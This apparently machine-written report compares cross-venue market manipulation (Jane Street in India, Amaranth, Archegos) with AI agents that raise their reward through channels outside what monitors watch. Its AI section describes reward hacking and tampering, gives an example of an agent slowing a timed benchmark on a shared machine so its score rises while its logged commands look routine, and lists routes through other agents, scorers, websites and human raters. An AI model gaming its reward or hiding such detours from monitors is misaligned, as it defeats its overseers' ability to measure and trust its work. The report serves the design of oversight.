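# Monitoring AI agents that reach their objectives through indirect channels

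## How an actor can act in one place and gain in another

Cross-venue manipulation is trading in one market to move a price so that a position held in another market pays off. It is hard to police because someone watching only the first market sees clumsy, often losing trades, while someone watching only the second sees what looks like a lucky bet. In 2025, India's securities regulator accused the trading firm Jane Street of doing this with shares and index options.

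AI agents can do something similar. In this report, an agent is an AI system that takes many steps with tools (commands, browsing, trades) to complete a task. It can raise its score through a shared machine, another agent or the person who grades it, while the system its monitors watch looks normal. Finance has a much longer record of such conduct and of attempts to catch it, so we start with its vocabulary.

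### Venues, derivatives and arbitrage

A venue is a place where trades are made and recorded, such as a stock exchange, a futures exchange, or the books of a bank that deals in swaps privately with its clients. The same economic exposure often trades in different forms on several venues. For example, a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, while a derivative, a contract whose value depends on those shares, may trade elsewhere. The shares are the derivative's underlying asset. The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, lists futures, options and swaps as derivatives, and under its definition the underlying asset can be almost anything with a price, including an index or another derivative.

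Arbitrage ties these prices together. An arbitrageur buys in one market and sells the same or an equivalent thing in another to collect the difference. Suppose the shares in an index cost 100 and pay no dividend, and borrowing that 100 until a futures contract expires costs 1. The future should then trade at about 101. If heavy buying lifts it to 103, a trader can buy the shares, sell the future, and keep 2 at expiry. Enough traders doing this will push the shares up and the future down until the gap is too small to be worth trading. None of them needs to know why the future rose. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how a fund manager's algorithm sold a large quantity of index futures during the US "flash crash" of May 2010. Some of the buyers were arbitrageurs who sold the shares, or a fund tracking them, to offset their purchases, which spread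 the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

The contract itself can link two markets more directly. Many derivatives are cash-settled, which means that at expiry one side pays the other a sum based on a published price, and nobody delivers the barrels or shares. Anyone who moves that price changes the payment, with no arbitrageur in between. Kumar and Seppi (1990), in *Future Manipulation With "Cash Settlement"*, showed in a two-period model that traders with no special information can expect a profit from taking a futures position and then trading in the spot market, where the asset itself changes hands, to shift the settlement price. Competition among manipulators drives that profit to zero as their number grows. The market being manipulated can be larger than the one where the manipulator gains. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*,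 found traders pushing the price of bitcoin on an exchange that handled about thirty times as much trading, in a typical five minutes, as the contract they were trying to profit from.

### Trigger, link and target

Ledgerwood and Carpenter (2012), in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, split a manipulation into three parts. The trigger is the act that moves a price, the target is the position that gains from the movement, and the nexus is the link between them. The split is based on the difference between price-making trades, which help to set a price, and price-taking positions, which receive whatever price results.

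One example is a market for flats. Two-bedroom units sell for about $500,000, and buyers and sellers rely on an index that averages recent sales. The index contains nineteen sales at that price. You sell your own flat for $100,000, which costs you $400,000 compared with a normal sale, and the average of the twenty sales drops to $480,000. Other owners lower their prices to match. You then buy 50 flats at the index price, saving $20,000 on each, or $1 million in total, and come out $600,000 ahead. The scheme is profitable only if other people keep trusting the index and the price falls by more than $8,000 a flat.

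The example also explains why a trader with a small share of the market can do this, if they are willing to lose some money in it. Competition restrains people from moving prices in their own favour but does very little to stop them from moving prices against themselves. An owner who asks $700,000 will find no buyer, because every other seller is cheaper, while an owner who asks $100,000 has no competition.

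Some triggers don't lose money, though. Spreading a false rumour costs nothing, and a firm with market power profits from the trigger itself. Ledgerwood and Carpenter give the case of KeySpan, a New York electricity supplier that bid high in the capacity market while holding a swap that paid more when the price of generating capacity rose. Staff at FERC, the federal energy regulator, found the bids neither fraudulent nor uneconomic and moved in 2008 to close the matter. The Department of Justice pursued the same conduct under antitrust law, and KeySpan agreed to pay $12 million.

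A loss can also disappear from the accounts. FERC accused Energy Transfer Partners, a gas company, of selling at a loss in Houston to push down the local price index, and the company settled for $30 million. It allegedly did this partly by selling gas it had bought at the index price. If one firm makes nearly all the sales that set an index, its average selling price is close to the index, so it sells that gas for about what it paid and a screen for losing trades would find little.

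### When it pays

The arithmetic is short:

profit = N × d − X

N is the size of the position, d is the price movement, and X is the cost of causing it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, uses this form and subtracts fixed costs and the expected cost of detection and punishment. Ledgerwood and Carpenter express the same idea by requiring that the gain per unit times the size of the target exceed the loss per unit times the size of the trigger.

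A trader might hold swaps with a bank that give an exposure of 1,000 million to a share index. Just before the swaps settle, the trader buys the index's shares on the exchange, fast and at poor prices, then sells them after settlement. These trades lose 1 million but raise the index by 0.5% when the swaps settle. The swaps therefore gain 0.5% of 1,000 million, or 5 million, for a net profit of 4 million. The exchange's overseer has a complete and accurate record of the share trades, but that record shows only the 1 million loss.

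At that cost the trader would break even with an exposure of only 200 million, so there is a lot of room for error. A large enough push would still wipe out the profit. In Ledgerwood and Carpenter's model, which has straight-line supply and demand, the cost of the trigger grows roughly with the square of the movement. In the example, a 1% push costs 4 million and nets 6 million, a 2% push costs 16 million and nets 4 million, and a 2.5% push makes no profit. Any smaller push makes money, so a manipulator can misjudge the market quite badly and still profit. Nechepurenko shows that making the position ever larger does not bring unlimited profit either, provided that trading costs climb steeply as the position nears the most that the market can absorb.

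The loss is only a weak warning sign for the exchange's overseer. Ledgerwood and Carpenter point out that about half of all trades in a fair market lose money, and a trader can nearly always describe a bad trade as a sensible bet on private information. The order of events doesn't prove manipulation either, since an honest hedger also sets up a position before the price moves. The relative size of the positions is a better clue. In their model, a manipulation is profitable only if the target is larger than the trigger, so a smaller target counts as a hedge. But that test works only for someone who can see all of the trader's positions, which they call "a rather strong assumption", and derivatives bought privately may be invisible to whoever is checking.

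European law's indicators of manipulation include trading on one venue to influence the price of the same instrument on another, and trading in one instrument to influence the price of a related one (European Union, 2021). Amendments in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) widen what can count as a motive. They let authorities consider traders who hold no significant position but stand to gain or lose substantially from a price in some other way, for instance because a fall would force them to post more collateral on a loan. Authorities also need records to detect the practice. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, says effective oversight depends on timely information "across related markets", according to Mondo Visione, a financial markets news service.

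### The same parts in an AI agent

The link can be something other than a price. The Brattle Group (2021), the consultancy where Ledgerwood and Carpenter worked, describes it as any market-related linkage that the trigger can bias, and in the 2012 paper, the target can be as intangible as a reputation. The analysis might therefore fit an AI agent too, but checking this requires a few more terms.

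Reward is the number or judgement that counts as success for an agent, in training, in a test or in use. The scorer is the program, model or person that computes it. The overseen system is the part of the world that a monitor records and checks, such as the folder an agent works in and the commands it runs there. An indirect channel is a route from the agent's actions to its reward that passes through something outside the overseen system.

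Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a program, and the scorer divides the old version's running time by the new version's. Both versions run on a machine that the agent also uses for its own work. Just as the old version starts its timed run, the agent launches a long calculation, which it has permission to do. This slows the old version from 10 seconds to 15. The calculation finishes before the new version runs, and the new version takes 10 seconds. The score is therefore 1.5, even though the program is no faster. The monitor's log of the agent's commands shows only one routine job. In this case, the calculation is the trigger, the shared processor is the link and the score is the target.

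*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a real bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Every move is legal, and a capable enough agent could use them to rewrite its own score, though the agent in the example is hypothetical.

Both examples are reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" for the narrower case where an agent interferes with the process that produces the reward: the scoring program, its inputs, or the human feedback that trains it. An agent that exploits a loophole in badly written rules hacks its reward without tampering, and may never leave the overseen system. In 2021 they thought that agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously.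 In July 2026, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that this judgement was out of date.

Indirect channels fall into five rough kinds.

| Channel | What the agent might do | How its reward rises |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | Load a common machine or change a common file | Something the scorer depends on runs differently |
| Other agents | Send a message or leave work for another agent | The other agent supplies an answer or takes a step the first could not |
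| The scorer and its data | Alter the scoring program, its inputs or its training feedback | The same work earns a higher number |
| Outside websites | Post or edit a page | The scorer later reads the page as evidence |
| People | Flatter, pressure or mislead a rater | The rating improves and the work does not |

The last row describes the oldest of the five worries. Everitt and colleagues cite a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to collect more "likes". If the hypothesis is right, these systems were increasing their own reward by influencing people well before anyone gave them tools.

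The comparison between traders and agents has to be tested, because it might fail in at least two ways. A trader's loss and gain are both in money, which is why a loss is a clue. An agent's detour may take a few extra commands that its reward does not count, so X is close to zero and there is no loss to look for. In that respect the agent is more like someone spreading a false rumour than someone selling a flat too cheaply. A trader also chooses N and can build up a position before pushing the price, whereas an agent usually takes its reward as given.

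Other differences favour the overseer of an AI agent. A regulator may not know that a swap exists, while a company that trains or tests an agent normally set up the scorer and knows the target. Intent may also be easier to establish. Ledgerwood and Carpenter concede that a case may be very hard to prove from trading data alone, without emails, recordings or a whistleblower. But many agents write out their reasoning as they work, though how far anyone can rely on it is a separate question.

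Nobody can watch everything an agent touches, so overseers have to choose which channels to monitor. Financial regulators have spent years and a good deal of money joining up records from different venues. The successes and remaining failures of those joined records are useful evidence for overseers of agents only to the extent that monitoring agents resembles monitoring financial markets.

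## Jane Street and the Indian index options market

India had most of what joined records are supposed to provide, because one regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), oversees shares, futures and options, and Jane Street traded all of them on the National Stock Exchange (NSE). Yet SEBI began its inquiry only in April 2024, after press reports about a New York lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its secret Indian options strategies.

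SEBI set out its case in an interim order of 3 July 2025, which the National Stock Exchange of India sent to brokers the same day in *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The investigation is still open, so the order's claims of manipulation are allegations, which Jane Street denies. Amounts are in crore, where one crore is 10 million rupees, or roughly $117,000 at the time of the order.

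### Why a small market could move a large one

Most of the case concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. An option on the index is either a call, which pays if the index finishes above a fixed level called the strike, or a put, which pays if it finishes below.

SEBI converted options into cash equivalents to compare them with shares. An option that gains half a rupee when the index rises by one rupee counts as half a unit of the index, a sensitivity traders call delta. On 17 January 2024, a day when Bank Nifty options expired, options turnover measured this way was ₹10,317,127 crore, 353 times the ₹29,225 crore turnover in the 12 shares. When SEBI added futures on the shares and on the index to the share turnover, the ratio fell to 98. Both ratios would be smaller if they measured money paid rather than exposure. In SEBI's example, one rupee spent on options close to expiry buys the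 same exposure as 100 rupees of shares.

The size of the options market did not steady the index, because the exchange calculates the index from share prices. About 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options that day, while only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of its biggest banks. Most option traders therefore took the index as given. In the formula profit = N × d − X, the cost X of moving the index depended on the smaller share market, while the position N was limited only by the larger options market.

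### 17 January 2024

Bank Nifty opened at 46,574, down from 48,125 at the previous day's close. The press attributed the fall to disappointing results from HDFC Bank.

Between 09:15 and 11:47, Jane Street bought ₹4,370 crore of bank shares and futures, including ₹1,852 crore of shares. It was by far the largest net buyer, with 15% to 25% of all trading in nearly every one of these shares. Over the same period it bought puts and sold calls, positions that gain when the index falls. This added ₹32,115 crore of bearish exposure, 7.3 times the size of its share and futures purchases.

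Jane Street's positions were most lopsided in the first eight minutes, when it bought ₹572 crore of the six main banks' shares and futures and built ₹8,751 crore of bearish exposure through options. The index rose by about 600 points to 47,177 during that time.

At 11:49 Jane Street started selling, and by the close it had sold nearly all of the morning's purchases and some index futures as well. The index closed at 46,064. Jane Street lost ₹61.6 crore on the shares and futures and made ₹734.9 crore on Bank Nifty options, a net gain of about ₹673 crore.

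The loss was small compared with what the options could earn. A 1% fall in the index is worth roughly ₹320 crore on ₹32,115 crore of exposure, so a fall of about 0.2%, or 90 points, would have covered the loss. The index fell more than 1,100 points between 09:22 and the close.

It is harder to say how much of the morning rise and the afternoon fall Jane Street caused. SEBI compared the price of each of Jane Street's trades with the price of the trade just before and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank's shares, this gives an upward push of 1,653 rupees from Jane Street during the morning and a downward push of 1,659 rupees from everyone else. The shares cost about 990 rupees and fell by 6.45 over the period, so 1,659 rupees cannot be how far they would have fallen without Jane Street. The method adds up thousands of small upticks, many of which the next trade reversed. The total is decent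 evidence that Jane Street bought aggressively, but it is not an estimate of where the price would otherwise have been.

### Working back from the profits

SEBI treated four companies as one trader. It linked them through the domain janestreet.com, which all four gave when opening their trading accounts, then checked the link against financial statements and ownership filings. US trading records use customer identifiers for a similar purpose. Overseers of AI agents would need some equivalent to connect several agents working for one user.

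It then added up each company's profits and losses from January 2023 to March 2025.

| Company (₹ crore) | Index options | Stock futures | Index futures | Shares | Total, including stock options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street Singapore | 31,416 | −6,539 | −105 | 0 | 25,637 |
| Jane Street Asia Trading | 7,650 | −669 | −86 | −1 | 6,930 |
| JSI Investments | 4,392 | 0 | 0 | −287 | 4,105 |
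| JSI2 Investments | −169 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −169 |
| Group | 43,289 | −7,208 | −191 | −288 | 36,502 |

The group gained ₹43,289 crore in index options and lost ₹7,687 crore in stock futures, index futures and shares. JSI Investments, an Indian company, took nearly all of the loss on shares. India does not let foreign portfolio investors buy and sell the same shares within a day, and SEBI says the group used its Indian company for those trades. The group's Singapore company made most of the options profit and recorded no profit or loss on shares. Someone checking accounts one at a time would have had trouble connecting the share losses to the options profit, although the Singapore account alone contained both large futures losses and large options gains.

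Bank Nifty accounted for 40% of the index options profit, so SEBI narrowed its search to the 30 trading days with the highest profit in Bank Nifty options. Options expired on 19 of those days. SEBI cut the 19 to 17 after a minute-by-minute check, then added one day from an earlier review.

On 15 of the 18 days, SEBI found the same pattern as on 17 January, in which Jane Street traded heavily in shares and futures and later reversed those trades. On the other three, it alleged "extended marking the close", which means pushing the index near the end of the day to change what expiring options pay. Their payout depends on average prices in the last half hour. On 10 July 2024, for example, Jane Street sold ₹2,800 crore of shares and futures in the final hour and ended the day with ₹44,154 crore of bearish options exposure.

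Over the 18 days, Jane Street made ₹4,474 crore on Bank Nifty options and lost ₹201 crore in same-day trading of the shares and futures. Only about ₹1 crore of that loss came from the three marking-the-close days, when there was no earlier burst of buying to reverse, so a search for losing trades would have found almost nothing then.

Working backwards from large payoffs is efficient because there are far fewer of them than trades. Overseers of AI agents could do the same by starting with surprisingly high scores and then reading the logs behind them. But SEBI looked only at days when the options had paid off well. Prices had therefore likely moved in Jane Street's favour on all of them, and we cannot tell from this sample whether similar trading lost money on other days. The 18 days also account for only about a tenth of the group's index options profit. SEBI acknowledged that profits do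 not prove illegality, and said that other days and other indices might deserve investigation.

### What surveillance missed

On 23 July 2024, SEBI asked the exchange to examine Jane Street's trading, and the exchange submitted its report on 13 November. The order's chronology gives the report's date but not its findings. The only available account of the findings comes from Jane Street's submissions to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI. The firm said that neither the exchange's report nor a December 2024 report by SEBI's own surveillance department found evidence of manipulation, according to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026).

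Both reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes Jane Street's most profitable day in Bank Nifty options, 17 January 2024. If Jane Street describes the reports accurately, two teams examined that period and found no manipulation. A third team, which SEBI set up in December 2024, reached the opposite preliminary view by 4 February 2025.

One possible reason is that they measured different things. In a caution letter of 6 February 2025, the exchange told Jane Street that its delta was abnormally high while its net open interest, a measure based on outstanding contracts, was small. SEBI's new team had started from risk in cash-equivalent terms. By that measure, according to SEBI's order, the group ran by far the largest positions. Perhaps the records were good enough all along, but nobody had added them up in a common unit.

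The caution letter advised Jane Street to avoid large positions and to stop the trading pattern. SEBI alleges that the firm marked the close again on three days in May 2025, this time in options on Nifty, a broader share index. On 15 May it bought ₹4,911 crore of stock futures and ₹2,505 crore of index futures while holding options that gained if the index rose. It made no such purchases of shares, which SEBI saw as an attempt to look compliant. This would be a case of displacement, in which restricting an activity in one place moves it to another that is less closely watched. Futures would have been a poor choice for avoiding notice, though, because the letter had mentioned them too.

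The options profits from the 18 days and the three days in May total about ₹4,843 crore, which SEBI called unlawful gains. SEBI barred the four companies from trading and lifted the bar after Jane Street deposited that amount.

### Arbitrage or manipulation

Index arbitrage can produce very similar records. Buying a put and selling a call with the same strike is equivalent to selling the index at that strike. If option prices imply a higher index than share prices do, an arbitrageur makes this options trade and buys the shares, as Jane Street did in the morning. The options expire that afternoon, so the arbitrageur no longer needs the shares and sells them. The purchase and the sale both move prices. SEBI accepts that trading in several segments at once breaks no rule.

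SEBI's table of option prices for the first eight minutes of 17 January allows a rough test. With only hours to expiry, the index level implied by a pair of options is the strike plus the price of the call minus the price of the put. For the options with a strike of 47,000, this gives:

| End of minute | Bank Nifty | Level implied by options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
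| 09:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 |
| 09:17 | 47,015 | 47,109 | 95 |
| 09:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 09:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

This helps Jane Street's case. The options were expensive compared with the shares, and the firm sold options and bought shares until the gap had almost closed. The price of the call fell from 480 rupees to 308 over those minutes even as the index rose, which fits badly with SEBI's claim that Jane Street's purchases inflated the calls it was selling. However, the test is imperfect because Jane Street had begun buying futures five seconds after the market opened and may have affected even the first row.

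The sizes of the trades are harder to explain as arbitrage, because an arbitrageur tries to match the two sides. In those eight minutes, Jane Street bought ₹572 crore and took on ₹8,751 crore of bearish exposure. Even at the widest gap, about 1.1%, arbitrage on ₹572 crore would have earned only around ₹6 crore. Most of the position was a bet that the index would fall. The imbalance also meets Ledgerwood and Carpenter's condition for a profitable manipulation, that the target be larger than the trigger.

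Jane Street told SEBI in August 2024 that the trades served to "remove unwanted delta" or "manage overall delta". This is plausible for the morning trades, since buying shares offsets part of a bearish options position. It is less convincing for the early afternoon, when Jane Street was selling shares and futures, which made its overall position more bearish, and its bearish options exposure kept growing until 13:53.

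Still, a firm is allowed to bet that the index will fall. It might hedge only part of the bet because the share market cannot absorb more, and it might drop the hedge once it is more confident. The index ended the day 510 points below its open, so a bearish position taken at the open would have made money without anyone pushing prices up first.

Both accounts are consistent with the joined records, which show who traded, when, how much and with what net exposure. SEBI inferred intent on the "preponderance of probability" from the size and aggressiveness of the trades, the quick reversals and the repetition over 15 days. That inference is reasonable, but Jane Street's trading programs and internal messages would test it better, because they might reveal whether the strategy counted its own effect on the index as a source of profit.

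### The dispute over documents

The tribunal has been considering the narrower question of what SEBI must hand over before Jane Street answers the allegations. At a hearing on 4 September 2026, the firm's lawyer asked for SEBI's correspondence with the exchange and for the complaint that, he said, had led SEBI to set up its new team. Jane Street again denied manipulation on 5 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The next day SEBI accused Jane Street of delay and called the amount of data the firm wanted "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026).

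Business Standard's *Sebi shares trade data with Jane Street, seeks response to allegations* (2026) reported that SEBI had already given Jane Street the time, quantity and price of actual trades. Jane Street also wanted order logs that identified the counterparties. SEBI replied that it had provided everything it relied on, and that the counterparties were irrelevant because it did not allege collusion.

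The logs could matter to the defence because Jane Street knows its own orders but needs the rest of the market's to examine SEBI's claims that the firm's trading moved prices and misled other traders. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

In September 2026, SEBI brought a smaller case of the same type, accusing two related entities of using alternating futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less liquid stocks and profit through options (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026).

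### Enforcement dates as training data

SEBI's list of 18 days is valuable to researchers, who rarely get dated examples of alleged manipulation. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) uses the list to test whether public prices alone could reveal the pattern. Working from minute-by-minute Bank Nifty index and option prices, Chen and Hybinette trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary data and so makes larger errors on unusual data. Its inputs were option prices, the volatility implied by those prices, and the speed at which delta changed. They trained it on data from 2022, set the alarm thresholds on data from 2023, and tested it on data from 2024.

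The model flagged all ten of the 2024 days on SEBI's list. It also flagged 31 others, so about 24% of its alerts matched the list. Adjusting for calm and volatile periods reduced the alerts from 41 to 26, but the model then missed three of the listed days.

Chen and Hybinette regard 24% as a minimum, because SEBI examined only highly profitable days and some of the other 31 alerts may reflect the same conduct. A very similar pattern of inputs triggered the alerts on listed and unlisted days. But there were only three inputs, and the researchers concede that extreme days in general might show the same pattern. Two of the highest-scoring unlisted days were 4 and 5 June 2024, when India was reacting to its election results.

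The minimum also holds only if SEBI is right about the listed days, which no tribunal has decided. All or very nearly all of the 18 were expiry days, because SEBI filtered for them. Delta moves quickly near expiry even without manipulation, so the model may partly have learned to recognise expiry. Chen and Hybinette compared the ten days with others at the same distance from expiry, but they chose those other days from ones the model had not flagged, so a difference between the groups is less surprising.

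SEBI's dates are therefore useful for checking whether a detector misses known cases, but much less useful for measuring false alarms. They also cover two kinds of conduct, and marking the close left a weaker signal than the buy-and-reverse pattern. Several of the other models Chen and Hybinette tried missed one of the marking-the-close days.

On 10 July 2024, public prices showed hardly any trace of Jane Street's trading. SEBI described a sharp fall in the index near the close, but Chen and Hybinette found the final hour nearly flat. SEBI's own figures support them, since index futures were at 52,283 when Jane Street started selling and 52,312 at the end. Its sales may have stopped the index from rising, which would have been just as profitable as pushing it down, but public prices would not show a rise that Jane Street had prevented. The exchange's account-level records show that Jane Street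 made more than 35% of the trades by value in the banks' stock futures during that hour, but they cannot establish how far the index would have risen without it.

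## Amaranth and Archegos: positions held outside the regulator's view

SEBI could look up every account that Jane Street held on the Indian exchange. Nobody could see all the positions of Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund of about $8 billion that dominated US natural gas trading in 2006, until after it collapsed. Amaranth traded gas futures on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), which had a duty to police the size of traders' positions. It also used the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), an electronic market, to trade swaps that paid out according to NYMEX's final futures price. Congress had exempted electronic energy markets from most regulation in 2000, partly at the request of the energy company Enron, so ICE had no position limits and no routine government oversight.

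The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) reconstructs Amaranth's trading from NYMEX and ICE records. A NYMEX future could end in gas delivery in Louisiana, while an ICE swap always settled in cash, but the difference hardly mattered to a trader who never meant to deliver gas. Brian Hunter, Amaranth's lead gas trader, told a puzzled colleague at another firm that the two contracts "settle the same", but that NYMEX sent warning letters and ICE did not.

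### What NYMEX could see

NYMEX reviewed any trader who held more than 12,000 contracts for a single month, and could order the trader to reduce the position. Amaranth passed that level nearly every month in 2006, and NYMEX usually responded by raising the level. As in India, whether a position looked alarming depended a lot on the measure used. In mid-June, NYMEX staff calculated that Amaranth held 46% of the outstanding futures for August 2006 and 79% of those for March 2008. When they included the options and swaps traded on NYMEX, the shares fell to 22% and 39%, and the staff took no action.

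Neither measure included ICE. When NYMEX checked again on 24 July, Amaranth held the following positions. A minus sign marks a short position, which gains when the price falls.

| Delivery month | NYMEX | ICE | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | −54,074 | −16,879 | −70,953 |
| October 2006 | +24,136 | −21,881 | +2,255 |
| January 2007 | +48,692 | +25,605 | +74,297 |

NYMEX missed about a quarter of the September position and a third of the January one. For October, its records showed a large bet on rising prices, but positions on ICE almost completely offset it. An overseer with only some of the records can therefore overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it, and might order a trader to cut a position that is really a hedge.

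### How the positions moved

On 8 August, NYMEX told Amaranth to start reducing its September position, which was then about 45% of the outstanding futures. The exchange said it was generally comfortable with about a third.

Amaranth first moved the position to another month. Between 7 and 9 August, it cut its short position in September futures from 53,979 contracts to 24,290 and raised its October short position from 47,995 to 73,210, so the total fell by only about 4%. NYMEX could see this and objected on 9 August. Amaranth's compliance officer replied that he had thought NYMEX was concerned only about the expiring month. The next day NYMEX estimated that Amaranth held 63% of October futures and told it to start cutting immediately. By 11 August the fund had cut its share of September futures to about 29%, and NYMEX was satisfied.

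Meanwhile, Amaranth was adding swaps for the same months on ICE. Its short position for September and October across both exchanges grew from about 102,000 contracts at the end of July to about 170,000 on 21 August and about 195,000 on 29 August, the last day of trading for the September contract. Each contract covered 10,000 units of gas (a unit is a million British thermal units), so a one-cent change in the price per unit was worth $100 a contract, or $19.5 million on the whole position.

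Amaranth's trades are a clearer case of displacement than Jane Street's alleged switch to futures. Moving the position was easy because ICE offered a near-perfect substitute. NYMEX could see the shift from September to October contracts but not the position moved to ICE, so by its own figures the order appeared to have worked.

Factors other than regulation also influenced where Amaranth traded. In late May it had moved positions the other way, from ICE to NYMEX, to reduce the collateral it had to post. ICE was also the busier market for these contracts in late August. Still, the timing suggests that the order was the main reason for the move to ICE. Hunter had already given a motive in April, when he wrote of ICE, "one thing that's nice is there are no expiration limits".

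The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that the CFTC, the futures regulator, had no power to limit positions on ICE, even if it learned that a trader's combined holdings were excessive.

In its last intervention, on the morning of 29 August, NYMEX asked Amaranth not to trade heavily in the final half hour, when trades would set the September settlement price. Amaranth stopped selling on both exchanges soon after 1:15 p.m. Centaurus, a rival hedge fund that believed September gas was too cheap, had been buying all day and kept buying. With the largest trader on the other side gone, the price rose by about 60 cents in the last hour, and Amaranth lost nearly $600 million that day. When Hunter predicted that the CFTC would investigate, another trader answered, "until they monitor swaps no big deal".

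Between late August and mid-September, Amaranth's gas positions lost more than $2 billion, and the fund had to liquidate its whole portfolio.

### Selling at the close

The Senate staff complained that Amaranth's positions that summer were too large. The manipulation case concerned three earlier days on which futures expired. FERC's *Order Affirming Initial Decision and Ordering Payment of Civil Penalty* (2011) gives the positions and prices.

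| Expiry day, 2006 | Short swaps | Futures sold in the final half hour | Share of trading in that half hour | Settlement price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 14,005 | nearly 3,000 | 19.4% | $7.11 |
| 29 March | about 15,000 | 1,300 | 15.0% | $7.23 |
| 26 April | 16,902 | about 2,600 | 14.4% | $7.20 |

The settlement price was the volume-weighted average price of all NYMEX trades in the final half hour. Amaranth could lower that average by selling futures then, and gain on its short swaps. In the terms used earlier, the sales were the trigger, the settlement formula was the link and the swaps were the target.

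Suppose that on 24 February Amaranth's selling lowered the price it received for its futures by an average of 20 cents, but lowered the settlement price by only 10 cents, because the settlement price was an average that included other people's trades. Selling 3,000 futures would then have cost $6 million, and the swaps would have gained $14 million. With these assumed price effects, 6,000 swaps would have been enough to break even. FERC says this dilution is why the swap position had to be much larger than the futures position.

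The actual price fell from nearly $7.45 to below $7.00 during that half hour. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, so the case also relied on how Amaranth prepared. It normally closed out its futures before the final half hour. On 24 February it began the day short 1,729 futures, bought until it held more than 3,000, and then sold nearly all of them at the close. Hunter had told his execution trader to have plenty of futures ready to sell. He wrote to a colleague that the price needed "to get smashed on settle" and described the strategy as a bit of an experiment.

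Messages like these make it much harder to believe an innocent explanation, such as an honest decision to get rid of unwanted futures. The public record in the Jane Street case has no such messages.

The CFTC's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Charges Hedge Fund Amaranth* (2007) alleged that Amaranth attempted manipulation on the February and April dates, with most of the swaps held on ICE. NYMEX noticed the April selling and asked Amaranth to explain it. According to the complaint, Amaranth answered with false statements.

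### Two regulators and one trader

The CFTC sued on 25 July 2007, and FERC, the energy regulator, opened its own case the next day. The trades were in futures, which the CFTC regulates, but the futures settlement price also affects prices for physical gas, which FERC regulates. The settlement price sets the price of any gas delivered under the futures, makes up most or all of the price in many monthly supply contracts, and influences the published indices that other contracts use.

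In 2005, Congress gave FERC power to punish manipulation "in connection with" the gas sales it oversees. FERC argued that this power covered a futures trader whose conduct moved the price of those sales, and in April 2011 it fined Hunter $30 million.

Hunter appealed, and the CFTC sided with him on jurisdiction, although it was suing him over much the same trading. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed with them on 15 March 2013 in *Hunter v. FERC*. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Court Rules FERC has no Authority to Police Natural Gas Futures* (2013), the court held that the CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over futures transactions, even those that affect prices in the physical markets FERC regulates.

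The decision was about who could punish Hunter, so it did not clear him of manipulation. He later settled with the CFTC for $750,000, a fortieth of FERC's fine. Investment Executive reported that the settlement permanently banned him from trading any CFTC-regulated product during the settlement period on its last trading day, and from trading natural gas products during the daily close. Amaranth itself had settled with the CFTC in 2009 for $7.5 million (CFTC, *Amaranth Entities Ordered to Pay a $7.5 Million Civil Fine*, 2009). FERC announced a settlement with some of the Amaranth defendants at the same time. The law firm Ballard Spahr pointed out that in that deal Amaranth conceded the FERC jurisdiction that the court rejected four years later.

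FERC's economic argument was good, since the futures price did affect the market FERC was supposed to protect. But the regulator of an affected market may have no authority over the market where someone caused the effect. Similarly, if an AI agent disrupts a company's shared server, the company may have a complete log of the disruption but no power over the agent, while the agent's operator can stop it but doesn't have the log.

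The two agencies were also slow to share the data. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, told them to make new agreements on jurisdiction and information sharing. Inside Energy & Environment attributes this instruction partly to disputes over gas manipulation cases. The Hunter appeal then delayed the information-sharing agreement, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The agencies finalised the agreements three years late and, as Akin Gump noted, still disagreed about FERC's authority when financial trading affects physical energy prices.

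Congress dealt with ICE separately, in a 2008 law that let the CFTC regulate contracts on exempt electronic markets if they played a significant part in setting prices. In 2009, three years after Amaranth collapsed, the CFTC applied the law to ICE's main natural gas swap, which closed the gap the fund had used.

### Archegos and its banks

Archegos Capital Management was a family office that managed the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. Family offices have no outside investors and face fewer disclosure rules than hedge funds. Archegos built much of its exposure through total return swaps, private contracts in which a bank pays the client any gain on a company's shares and the client pays the bank a fee and any loss. The client posts only part of the shares' value as collateral, called margin. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so it appears as their owner instead of the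 client.

A client that takes swaps on 10% of a company's shares with each of five banks has exposure to half the company. Each bank might buy 10% of the shares and set its margin on the assumption that it could sell them gradually if the client failed. But all five banks would then try to sell at once, so each would have badly underestimated its risk even though its own records were accurate.

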